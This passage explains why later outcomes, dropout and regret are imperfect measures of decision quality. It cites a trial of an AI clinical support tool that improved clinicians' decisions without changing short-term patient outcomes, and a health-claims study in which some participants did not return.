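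The remaining substitute is later outcomes, such as whether users regret their choice or patients recover. Outcomes matter most in the end, but they appear slowly and depend on much besides the decision. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) reports a large randomized trial in which an AI tool improved the quality of clinicians' decisions without significantly changing short-term patient outcomes. Many patients get better whatever the clinician decides, so a trial that measured only recovery could have missed the improvement in decisions.

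People can also drop out before the outcome is known. In the study of health claims, 474 of 552 participants came back about eight days later to judge new claims without AI. If those who didn't return had learned less, or if more of them came from one group, the comparison would be misleading. Regret is also a limited measure because people see only the result of the choice they made. A parent who declines the promotion may be content years later without knowing whether accepting it would have been better.
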